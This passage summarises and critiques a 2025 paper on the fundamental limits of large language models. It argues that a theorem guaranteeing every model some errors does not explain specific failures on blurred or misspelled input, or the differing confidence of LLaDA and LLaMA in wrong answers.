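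*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer et al., 2025) traces failures in text, retrieval and vision-language models to common limits of computation and learning. One of its theorems shows that for any list of models a computer could generate, there is a set of questions and correct answers on which every model makes at least one mistake. The theorem doesn't explain why a particular model fails on blurred or misspelled input, or predict whether its confidence would fall when it did. Shared limits also can't be the whole explanation, since LLaDA and LLaMA differed so much in how confident they were in their wrong answers to the same misspelled problems.
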